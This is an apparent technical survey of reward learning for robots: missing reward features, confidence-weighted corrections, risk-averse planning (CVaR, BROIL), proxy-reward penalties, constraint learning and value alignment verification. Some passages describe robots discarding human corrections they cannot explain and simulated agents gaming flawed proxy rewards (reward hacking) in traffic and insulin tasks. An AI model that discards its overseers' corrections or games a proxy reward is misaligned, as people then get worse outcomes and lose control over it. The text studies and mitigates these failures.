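Suppose the robot records only height above the table, with k = 7 and λ = 1. A person pushes down with strength 5 and sideways with strength 1. A purely downward push of 5 would have had the same effect on height, so the wasted effort is 26 − 25 = 1 and β̂ is 3.5. If the person instead pushes sideways with strength 5 and down with strength 1, the wasted effort is 26 − 1 = 25 and β̂ is 0.14. The robot then infers that the person probably wasn't trying to change the height.

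It then adjusts how much it learns from the push:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (features after the push − features before)

The weights here are on costs, so the minus sign makes the robot favour paths like the corrected one. The step size is α, and p is the probability that the push concerned a feature the robot has. An ordinary learner sets p to 1. The robot barely changes its weights when p is near 0.

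To calculate p, the robot needs to know which values of β̂ to expect in each case. Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from twelve more people after telling them what to correct. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct other things still changed the recorded features noticeably, and an ordinary learner would have treated those side effects as preferences. To calibrate the method this way, a designer has to think of some examples of missing features in advance, and features nobody thought of may produce a different pattern.

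Another twelve people then used the finished system. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired path beforehand, so the researchers knew which path they were aiming for.

| Comparison with the fixed-β learner | Relevant feature present | Relevant feature missing |
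|---|---|---|
| Distance from the right feature values | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the learned weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Lower (p = 0.0025) |

The paper calls the distance in the upper row "regret", but it measures how far the path's features were from those of the desired path, not how much value the person lost. Participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. One would expect these ratings from a method that stops the robot from drawing wrong conclusions but doesn't supply the missing feature.

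### What to do after a warning

When warned, Milli's robot obeys the human, while Bobu's can discard her input. Suppose the delivery robot lacks the clearance feature and starts with equal weights on speed and battery. If it discards input it can't explain, it keeps those weights and takes A, which is worth 0.52. If it obeys the unreliable human, its deliveries are worth 0.62 on average. The loss from obeying her never exceeds her own value loss, which is 0.04 per delivery here.

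Discarding input makes more sense when the person can still intervene. Someone who pushes the arm away from a vase has protected the vase for the moment, and the robot only has to avoid learning something false. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification.

They call it a fundamental problem that a rich model can explain almost anything. A robot with many features will usually find weights that nearly fit one demonstration, and it will treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. It needs many demonstrations from varied situations to rule out these false explanations, because no wrong weighting is likely to fit them all. A test that finds no missing feature after a few similar demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the feature list is complete.

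### When the records leave out what the expert saw

Some designers learn from existing records, such as hospital data, and cannot ask for more demonstrations. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who choose one treatment for patients with low blood pressure and another for everyone else. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure but the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that the more common treatment is better and that doctors choose the wrong one a quarter of the time.

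Benac and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the experts acted nearly optimally, and ask how much hidden information would be needed to make their actions look that way. The method has two phases:

1. Fit one reward function to all the records with ordinary IRL, then freeze it.
2. For each patient or episode, find the smallest adjustment to the reward that makes the recorded actions look close to optimal.

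The adjustments apply only in certain regions of the recorded data, and a penalty keeps them small. Their average size measures how much information may be missing, and their location shows where similar records led to different decisions.

In a simulated navigation task, a hidden signal told the expert whether to turn left or right at one point. Ordinary IRL predicted the expert's actions near that point with 68% accuracy, while the adjusted model achieved over 99%. The average adjustment was 1.2, compared with 1.1 when the same signal controlled two turns and 2.7 when two separate signals did. The adjustment therefore depended on the amount of hidden information, not the number of decisions.

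The method gave similar results on records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive features | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All recorded features | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence, because the method can fit up to 120 numbers to each patient's stay. The adjustment column is more informative. Adding features that hardly predict treatment left the adjustment unchanged, while adding the useful ones cut it by more than half. The adjustment stayed well above zero even with every recorded feature included, which suggests that the clinicians used information missing from the database, disagreed with each other, or made mistakes. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations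 because it assumes that the experts are near-optimal.

It also detects missing information only if that information varies from one episode to the next. Suppose the human takes B on quiet days and C on crowded ones, and the robot doesn't record crowding. She then makes different choices in the same recorded situation, and the adjustments would reveal this. If she takes B every day because it always has good clearance, a single reward that favours B explains her behaviour.

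The size of the adjustment does not bound the loss. It depends on modelling choices such as the policy's randomness, which Benac and colleagues keep fixed across comparisons. The method also does not recover the missing information. Someone who knows the task has to look at the regions it identifies and work out what the experts could see there.

### Choosing which feature to add

If there are several candidate features and each needs a new sensor, the designer must choose which to add first. Haug and colleagues propose a greedy rule. From a fixed list of features that the teacher can provide, they add the one that lowers the teaching risk most, retrain the robot, and repeat. Each added feature becomes a new row of the matrix A. They exclude the true reward from the list because adding it would bring the risk to zero at once.

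When the robot simply lacks some of the human's features, the rule is to add the missing feature with the largest weight. A delivery robot that records only speed has a teaching risk of 0.79. Adding battery lowers it to 0.77, while adding clearance instead lowers it to 0.15, so the rule picks clearance. Once each feature is scaled from 0 to 1, the person applying the rule therefore only needs to know which missing feature matters most to her.

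The 2018 tests used 100 random grids with 70 available features each. The greedy rule did significantly better than adding features at random. Another version simulated the robot's training with each candidate feature and added the one that led to the best performance. It did slightly better than the greedy rule, but it took far longer to run and required the teacher to know the robot's learning algorithm. If the real robot learned differently from the simulated one, two policies that the real robot can't tell apart could perform very differently.

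On smaller grids with a few valuable blocks and a few harmful ones, the rule usually began with one of those blocks, which are the places a robot most needs to recognise.

Choosing one feature at a time can miss the best combination. Suppose the human cares equally about two features and not at all about a third. One sensor measures the first feature, another measures the second, and a combined sensor measures the sum of all three. For a robot with no features, the combined sensor lowers the risk from 1 to 0.58, while either of the others lowers it only to 0.71, so a robot following the rule installs the combined sensor first. Adding one of the others next lowers the risk to 0.5, but the two single-feature sensors together would have lowered it to zero.

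Like the teaching risk, the rule also doesn't account for which policies exist. A delivery robot that records only clearance can lose 0.14 while matching the human on that feature, for example by taking C on 70% of deliveries and D on the rest. The rule adds speed, which lowers the teaching risk from 0.64 to 0.15, while battery would lower it only to 0.62. But adding either feature would bring the actual loss to zero, so the designer should buy a battery gauge if it is cheaper than a speed sensor.

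### Learning a feature from a person

The missing feature may not be on any list of candidates. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets people teach it to the robot directly. When the robot cannot explain a person's input, it asks for feature traces. To give one, the person guides the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, so that the feature decreases steadily along the way. For example, to teach closeness to people, the person could start the delivery robot right beside someone and lead it away into an open hallway.

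A neural network then learns a function of the robot's raw state that falls along every trace. For any two states on the same trace, training makes it likely that the earlier one has the higher value:

P(earlier state has more of the feature) = exp(φ(earlier)) / (exp(φ(earlier)) + exp(φ(later)))

A trace of 20 states provides 190 pairs of states, so one trace gives the robot much more information about the missing feature than a demonstration of the whole task would. The robot then adds the feature to its list and learns a weight for it from the person's input, as it does for any other feature.

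A robot can learn a feature from a trace only if its sensors register that feature in some form. A robot whose cameras can't see people could not learn clearance this way. The person also has to know what the missing feature is and be able to vary it on purpose, which is harder for "handle this with care" than for a distance. If closeness to the laptop also falls along every trace, the network may learn that instead.

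The learned feature will contain errors, and the earlier bound for nearly complete features shows how to account for them. If the feature is wrong by at most η in every state and has weight m, the reward is wrong by at most mη, and the extra shortfall is at most

2mη / (1 − γ)

If the error is at most 0.1 and the weight is 0.5, this bound is 0.10 for a single choice of route, compared with the 0.35 that the robot could lose without the feature. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.0. The limit η must also hold in places the traces never reached, where neural networks are least reliable.

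Adding a feature can raise the bound. Without the clearance feature, the delivery robot's bound on the loss from taking D is zero. With it, the robot can infer from her always taking B only that the clearance weight is at most 4/7, so the bound rises to 0.40. The true loss is 0.35 in both cases. The designer therefore has to recompute the bound after every change to the feature list, and a higher bound doesn't mean that the new feature did harm.

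### Features that the demonstrations barely exercised

A feature can also be on the list and still have almost no influence on what the robot learns. Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee past a laptop may concentrate so hard on keeping the cup upright that the distance to the laptop varies from one attempt to the next. The robot then concludes that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

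P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the weight wᵢ. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature or just didn't attend to it.

The method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this variance with reference values from simulated policies, some that pursue the feature and some that ignore it. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variances and asks the person about them in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person gives a few more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When the robot fits its weights, it assumes a high βᵢ for each feature in the demonstrations where the person was attending to it and a low βᵢ in the others.

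In simulations with a robot arm, ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of four features. Up to five targeted demonstrations then recovered the reward better than demonstrations requested for randomly chosen features, by a margin that depended on which features were missing. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot performed well from the start, because paths that satisfied the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

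Merker and colleagues also asked twelve people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. They measured the change in reward as a fraction of the difference in reward between the worst and best paths.

| What people received before demonstrating | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| A demonstration of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 |

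The difference was statistically significant but only about 4% of the range. Part of it may come from the analysis, because only demonstrations given after an explanation received the separate values of βᵢ. The researchers argue that the other conditions gave no grounds for assuming which feature a person had attended to. The explanation always named the right feature, so this experiment tests whether people can use such a message, not whether the robot can find the feature.

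The variance test is unreliable where the surroundings never change. If the human always takes B, clearance is 0.7 on every delivery, which looks like careful control of the feature even if she has never thought about it. The designer can avoid this by collecting demonstrations in places where the feature would vary if the human ignored it.

The method needs a complete list of candidate features. Merker and colleagues take this list as given and note that recent language models make it easy to extract relevant features from a task description. In their own experiments, they used a language model only to shorten the list. They added four irrelevant objects to the scene, gave GPT-5.2 the task description and all eight features, and asked which features a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and well. Keeping only those features stopped the robot from asking about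 the distance to an apple or a fork and reduced the number of possible sets of neglected features from 256 to 16.

Shortening the list this way can remove a feature that matters to a particular owner. A language model's judgement about a typical person is useful for common concerns, such as keeping hot coffee away from a laptop. But if this owner keeps a medical device in the fruit bowl, the model may remove "distance to the bowl" from the list, and the robot will then never ask about it. A designer who uses a model to propose or remove features should show the owner both lists, because only she can notice that something she cares about is missing.

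## Setting the safety margin

How well a safety margin protects the human depends on how the robot's best estimate of the reward is wrong. Uncertainty about the weights of known features is easier to handle than uncertainty about the features themselves.

Suppose the delivery robot has only two candidate weightings left. The first, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), has a probability of 90%, and the second, (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), has 10%.

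| Route | Worth, first weighting | Worth, second weighting | Expected value | Average in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.668 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.644 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.419 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.469 | 0.19 |

A robot that maximises expected value takes A. The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases, which is better for B. With B instead of A, the human is 0.06 worse off if the likely weights are true and 0.30 better off if they aren't.

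### Planning for the worst plausible weights

Engineers often write a reward by hand after thinking about a few situations, and the robot later meets others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

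P(written weights, given true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that the robot collects in that environment when it follows the written weights. If the environment contains no lava, the lava total is zero whatever weights she writes, so the true weight on lava does not affect the product. The robot therefore cannot learn anything about the true weight on lava from her written reward, even if she gave lava a weight of zero.

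The robot then draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case score across the sample. Some of the sampled weights give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes around it.

The tests used simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map had 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it when it had a feature for lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain. The results were nearly as good when the written reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

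The method also helped with features that had always agreed in training. In one test, one sensor read lava as a target and another read it as grass, and the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors read as a target. This works only when some option does well on both features. In the earlier building where carpet equals 1 minus clearance, no route does well on both, and the pure route with the best worst case is still A, which loses 0.14.

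Worst-case planning has a subtler problem, which the paper's appendix explains. Adding a constant to a feature everywhere doesn't change which option has the highest expected value, but it can change which one has the best worst case. The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. Suppose the delivery robot scores each route by how much better it is than some reference route under each of the two weightings:

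| Reference route | Worst-case score of A | B | C | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.06 | −0.32 | A |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | −0.26 | B |
| C | −0.39 | −0.09 | 0 | C |

Each of these references has the best worst-case score because it scores zero under all weights, while every alternative scores below zero under at least one. A designer should therefore choose a reference that is acceptable in its own right. In the lava tests, the average features from the training environment worked best, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

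### Reducing the value at risk

Brown and Niekum use their bound both to judge a policy and to improve it. They start with the best policy under the most likely reward and estimate the 99% VaR of its loss from posterior samples, as before. They then try every way of changing the action in a single state, keep the change that lowers the VaR most, and repeat until no single change helps. In a grid of 81 cells with four actions, they compare 243 changes in each round.

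In a 2017 example, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The initial policy crossed red cells because the most likely reward made them only slightly worse, but the improved policy went around them.

This search can stop at a policy that can be improved only by making several changes at once. Brown, Niekum and Petrik note in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Even a policy with the best VaR can be risky. In the four-route example, route A has a 90% chance of losing nothing, so its 90% VaR is zero, while route B's is 0.06. A robot that minimises the 90% VaR takes A, despite its 10% chance of losing 0.39. At 95%, A's VaR rises to 0.39 and B's to 0.09, so the robot switches to B.

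### Balancing the average against the worst cases

The 2020 paper replaces VaR with CVaR, which includes the whole tail and is much easier to optimise. Its method, BROIL, maximises

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. Among the pure routes, B overtakes A once λ falls below about 0.92.

For tasks with many steps, BROIL solves a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software handles quickly. Its main unknowns are the occupancies u(s, a), the discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. Let Rᵢ be the i-th reward sampled from the posterior, pᵢ its probability and vᵢ = Σ u(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a) the policy's value under it. The programme is to maximise

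λ Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − λ) [σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − vᵢ)]

subject to u(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) u(s′, a)

where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. This condition says that visits to a state equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The bracket is the CVaR, with α = 0.9 for the worst 10%. The extra unknown σ marks where the tail begins. For route A and σ = 0.70, the bracket is 0.70 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.38, as in the table. Once the software has found the best u, the robot takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

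The solution can be a random policy. At λ = 0, the delivery robot does best by taking A on a random one in nine deliveries, on average, and B on the rest. This policy is worth 0.647 under both weightings, slightly more than B's worst case of 0.64. BROIL can also measure value relative to the human's demonstrations. Under this measure, if she always takes B, the robot also always takes B for any λ below 0.926.

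In one test, a robot could repair a factory machine at a known typical cost or leave it alone. Leaving it alone was cheaper on average but carried a small risk of very high costs, which grew as the machine aged. The robot never repaired the machine at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always repaired it in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two stages before that. Intermediate values of λ considerably improved the worst 1% of cases and only slightly reduced the expected value.

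The other test used a grid with red and white cells and one demonstration that avoided red. At λ = 0, the version that measured value relative to the demonstration never entered a red cell. The version without a reference took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might have negative reward too and the detour crossed more white cells. A designer who expects full caution to mean "avoid red" therefore needs the version that measures value relative to the demonstration.

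Both versions clearly beat a worst-case method and a maximum-entropy method. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior BROIL had optimised for, so the comparison doesn't show how the policies would perform under a person's true reward. Brown and colleagues also state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

The linear programme requires a list of states and a known model of the environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimises the same combination by gradient steps, so it also works with continuous states and actions and unknown dynamics. The posterior must still reflect the robot's uncertainty in states the expert never visited. Bajgar and colleagues train their approximate posterior only where they have data, so they recommend adding other trajectories, such as the robot's own, to the expert's.

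### Why these margins do nothing for a missing feature

Without a measure of clearance, the delivery robot scores B and D the same under every weighting. Their expected value, VaR and CVaR are therefore also the same, so no choice of λ can make the robot prefer B to D.

Planning for the very worst weights also doesn't help when B closes. D scores at least as well as A and better than C under every weighting that fits the human's choices of B, so the robot still takes D and loses 0.30.

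The lava experiment without a lava feature doesn't contradict this, because the raw measurements differed between lava and other terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't work well unless some candidate reward is close to the true one. A robot with enough raw measurements may meet this condition even if its designer forgot about lava, but a robot whose sensors give the same readings for B and D cannot.

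### Staying close to demonstrated behaviour

Protection against a missing feature has to come from something other than the robot's reward features, such as a record of what people normally do. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, which could be the human's own habits. They assume that the robot's reward and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 across the situations that the base policy produces. They then prove that

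true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The gains are improvements over the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the robot's occupancies, rescaled to sum to 1, are from those of the base policy:

χ² = Σ (robot's share)² / (base policy's share) − 1

The robot may only do things that the base policy sometimes does, because otherwise χ² is infinite. If the right-hand side is positive, the robot is better for the human than the base policy. To make that side as large as possible, the designer has the robot maximise its learned reward minus σ_learned √(1 − r²) × √χ².

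Suppose the delivery robot's reward counts only battery, and the base policy is the slightly unreliable human (β = 10). The correlation r is then 0.23. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst reward that has this correlation. With both gains in the same standardised units, it is

true gain ≥ r × learned gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (learned gain)²)

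| Robot's policy | Actual change for the human | Laidlaw's lower bound | Liu's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | +0.040 | −0.034 | −0.019 |
| Always D | −0.310 | −1.78 | −0.45 |
| A 15.2%, B 82.3%, D 2.5% | +0.010 | +0.005 | +0.010 |

Both bounds distinguish route B from route D, although the robot's reward gives them the same score. The human takes D on only 1.6% of deliveries, so the penalty for always taking D is about eight times the penalty for always taking B. Distinguishing the routes this way requires a record of which one she took, as did the earlier check for a missing feature.

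The protection gives up much of the possible gain. Always taking B would be best for her, but neither bound guarantees that it helps. The policy in the last row has a guaranteed gain because it changes each route's frequency in proportion to how far the route's battery score is from the average, but it captures only a quarter of the available gain. If a perfectly reliable human always took B, the robot would have no freedom.

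Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations with a deliberately flawed reward. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher values are better.

| Task | Base policy | Flawed reward, no penalty | Flawed reward, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
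| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented a disaster in all three tasks, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. These results use the best penalty strength tried, which a designer would struggle to identify without the true reward.

A penalty that compares only action choices can miss harmful changes in the states that result. Developers of language models usually use this kind of penalty. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the action choices but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty on occupancies covers both the robot's actions and the states it reaches.

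Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's in their experiments. They also offer a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which lets the designer see where the policy is most vulnerable among those features. But this version assumes that no relevant feature is missing, so the general version is a better choice for a designer who worries that one is.

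### Learning which behaviour is safe

People with different goals often obey the same rules. Drivers heading to different places, for example, all keep their distance from other cars. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build a set of safe policies without learning anyone's reward. The method, CoCoRL, assumes that each rule limits the expected total of some cost, and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. The weights and the limits can be unknown.

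The safety proof is short:

1. Every demonstrator keeps each cost within its limit.
2. A mixture of their feature expectations has a cost equal to the same mixture of their costs.
3. An average of numbers below a limit is also below it, so any policy with these feature expectations is safe.

All such mixtures form a convex set with flat sides, which the designer can describe with linear inequalities. A planner then finds the best policy in the set for the robot's new task. There is also a proof that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

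Suppose the building requires an average clearance of at least 0.5, and the robot has to be as fast as possible. If the robot has seen one person who always takes B and another who always takes C, it may use any mixture of B and C. It therefore always takes B, with a speed of 0.6. The fastest policy that obeys the rule takes A on 40% of deliveries and B on the rest, with an average speed of 0.72. The robot gives up 0.12 in speed because nobody has shown it that this mixture is allowed.

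The example also shows why a learned reward can't replace the rule. Any reward that makes the 40–60 mixture optimal must give A and B the same value. Always taking A is then optimal too, even though it breaks the rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that some tasks have this problem no matter which reward IRL returns.

The guarantee depends on the constraint features. If the robot records only speed and battery, D has the same features as B and counts as safe. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the designer can avoid this by using the occupancy of every state-action pair as a feature. D is then outside the safe set because nobody took it, but the robot can only mix the policies it has seen.

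The demonstrations must also be safe. If the designer estimates their features from recordings, the guarantee holds only up to a small violation ε, and the number of recordings needed per demonstrator grows with 1/ε². Even with exact features, the rule applies only on average. For example, a robot that takes A on 40% of deliveries has a clearance of 0.2 on those deliveries.

In small grids and a simulated road junction, every policy that CoCoRL found was safe, even when the robot had a new destination or the other drivers became more aggressive. Policies from IRL were often unsafe, and at the junction they violated speed limits and safe distances. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations at the junction to perform well. With fewer, the planner sometimes found no policy inside the safe set. The car then stopped before the junction and received no reward.

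*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a newer method that also learns from safe demonstrations but requires observable rewards. The method balances caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps, so it allows some of the risk that CoCoRL is designed to exclude.

### Deferring to the human

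The robot can also leave the choice to the human. This protects against a missing feature because she takes clearance into account even if the robot can't measure it. The unreliable human's own mistakes still lose 0.04 per delivery, and she has to spend time giving an order for every delivery. The obedience trial is one way to decide when the robot may stop deferring.

Asking only when the answer matters saves most of that time. In the two-weighting example, a robot that knew the true weights would choose the better of A and C and earn 0.707 on average, compared with 0.668 for the best route without asking. A question that reveals the true weights is therefore worth 0.039 per delivery, or 3.9 over a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to correcting a flawed reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot asks the designer to compare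 possible reward functions.

A robot that asks only when its candidate weightings disagree won't ask about a missing feature. If clearance is missing from its features and B is closed, all the weightings rank D highest. The designer can add a second trigger, such as asking before any route that people take on fewer than one delivery in twenty. The robot would then ask about D, and the human would see the route before the robot took it.

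### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Brown and colleagues compare a car that encounters an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, while a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would do much less harm.

It is hard to judge directly whether λ should be 0.9 or 0.5, but a designer can translate λ into a probability. BROIL counts the worst 10% of cases as if their total probability were

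λ × 10% + (1 − λ) × 100%

With λ = 0.8, a 10% chance counts as 28%, and with λ = 0.5 it counts as 55%. Among the four routes, B beats A on average if the probability of the second weighting is above 0.06/(0.06 + 0.30), or one in six. When the robot measures value relative to B, a designer who thinks a 10% chance of losing 0.30 should count as more than one in six should therefore set λ below 0.926.

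The size of the tail also matters. If the designer looks at the worst 20% instead of the worst 10%, A's CVaR rises from 0.38 to 0.54, and B overtakes A only when λ falls below 0.81. Brown and Niekum note that levels of 90% or more are common for VaR, and the BROIL tests used 95% and 99%.

An overconfident posterior can remove the safety margin. Suppose the robot sets β too high and so gives the second weighting a probability of 1% instead of 10%. The first weighting then makes up most of the worst 10% of cases for A, so A's CVaR is 0.668, above B's 0.64, and the robot takes A even at λ = 0. A designer should therefore check β before adjusting λ.

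For a penalty on unusual behaviour, the main choice is r. Liu and colleagues describe low values as giving strong robustness and high values as relying on the learned reward. The designer could estimate r by asking the human to rate some ordinary deliveries and comparing her ratings with the robot's reward. But rare choices can greatly affect r. In the battery example, a sample of 20 deliveries has a 72% chance of missing route D. Without D, the correlation is 0.39 instead of 0.23, so the robot would rely on its reward too much.

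Some methods leave the safety margin entirely to the designer. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks starting points and goals for new demonstrations near the edge of a forbidden region. The designer sets the distance by which a point must clear the estimated edge and the minimum probability that the point is safe. Points nearer the edge are more likely to produce demonstrations that reveal where it is, but they leave less room for error.

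### Can a cautious robot still be useful?

Critics say worst-case planning makes robots useless. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway because something could always go wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

When the weights are uncertain, there are good ways to reduce the loss from caution. The designer can raise λ, as BROIL was built to allow. More evidence also reduces the loss, even if λ stays the same. Once the robot has ruled out the second weighting, it takes A at every λ and the loss of 0.06 disappears. The robot can also ask about the pot of gold instead of avoiding it forever.

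The objection is harder to answer when features are missing. More data of the same kind doesn't raise the correlation r or add the missing feature, so the robot has to stay close to familiar behaviour indefinitely. It can become less cautious only if someone improves the reward or demonstrates more kinds of safe behaviour. Until then, a designer can check whether the cautious robot does better than the person it would replace. If it doesn't, the margin has removed the reason for using it.

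Standing still isn't always a safe fallback. A delivery robot that stops in a narrow corridor blocks everyone else, and a car that stops on a motorway is a hazard. The designer has to check the fallback against the human's values as carefully as any other policy.

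## Testing a finished robot against the human's values

A safety margin depends on the designer's model of what the human wants. Once the robot is finished, someone can also test it directly against the human's values. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. A tester prepares a short list of questions once and can then give it to any robot.

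They call a robot's policy ε-aligned in an environment if, from every state s,

value of the best policy from s − value of the robot's policy from s ≤ ε

Both values use the human's true reward, so the left side is the value loss. The limit must hold from every state, whereas bounds based on feature expectations average over starting states. A delivery robot that always takes C loses 0.05, so it is aligned for ε = 0.05 but not for ε = 0.01.

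The tester looks for the smallest set of questions that keeps two error rates low: the chance that a robot outside the tolerance ε passes, and the chance that a robot within it fails. In exact verification, ε and the rate of false passes are both zero.

A tester who knew the human's reward could also simulate each robot and compute its loss. This would require working out and evaluating a policy for every new robot. The test avoids that work, though it gives only a yes or no.

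### Which rewards pass

The exact test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally under some reward of its own. The tester has to find out whether that reward leads to behaviour that is also optimal for the human.

Brown and colleagues require every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward to be optimal under the human's. If the test required only that her best policy be among the best under the robot's reward, the all-zero reward would pass. So would the earlier weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on battery, which tie B with D.

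With linear rewards, a set of inequalities guarantees this. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and then following the human's best policy. For every state, every action a that is optimal for her and every action b that isn't, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a plane, which is called a half-space. The proof that these half-spaces are enough takes three steps:

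1. Under the robot's reward, departing once from the human's best actions and then returning to her policy always makes the result strictly worse.
2. A policy that no such departure can improve is optimal, so her policy is optimal under the robot's reward too.
3. All optimal policies have the same values, so her best actions strictly beat all others under the robot's reward. Any policy that is optimal for the robot therefore uses only those actions.

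A robot can violate an inequality and still be aligned. If two routes tie for best by the human's values, a robot that ranks one first and the other last fails the test, even though it loses nothing by taking its top-ranked route.

The four routes give three inequalities:

| Question | Condition on the robot's weights |
|---|---|
| B or A? | −0.3 × speed + 0.1 × battery + 0.5 × clearance > 0 |
| B or C? | 0.4 × speed + 0.4 × battery − 0.3 × clearance > 0 |
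| B or D? | 0.7 × clearance > 0 |

None of these conditions follows from the other two, so the tester needs all three. If there were a fifth route, E, with scores halfway between those of A and D, the condition for "B or E?" would be the average of the conditions for A and D, and the tester could leave it out. In larger tasks, a linear programme finds such redundant conditions. It removes one inequality and computes the lowest value its left side can take while the others hold. If that value is zero or more, the inequality is redundant.

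A test may need very few questions. Brown and colleagues used a simulated island with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational robot there. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and the other checks that it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

### Kinds of question

The number of questions depends on what the robot can answer. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

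| The tester asks for | Questions needed | Exact guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 | Yes |
| The reward in a state | At most k | Yes |
| The value of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Yes |
| A preference between two trajectories | Depends on the task | Yes, if the right answers leave only aligned weights |
| An action in a state | No finite number | No |

Answers about rewards give the tester linear equations to solve for the weights. The tester can use answers about values the same way after converting them into rewards, which also requires the values of the possible next states. A preference gives a half-space directly, so the tester doesn't need to know the weights.

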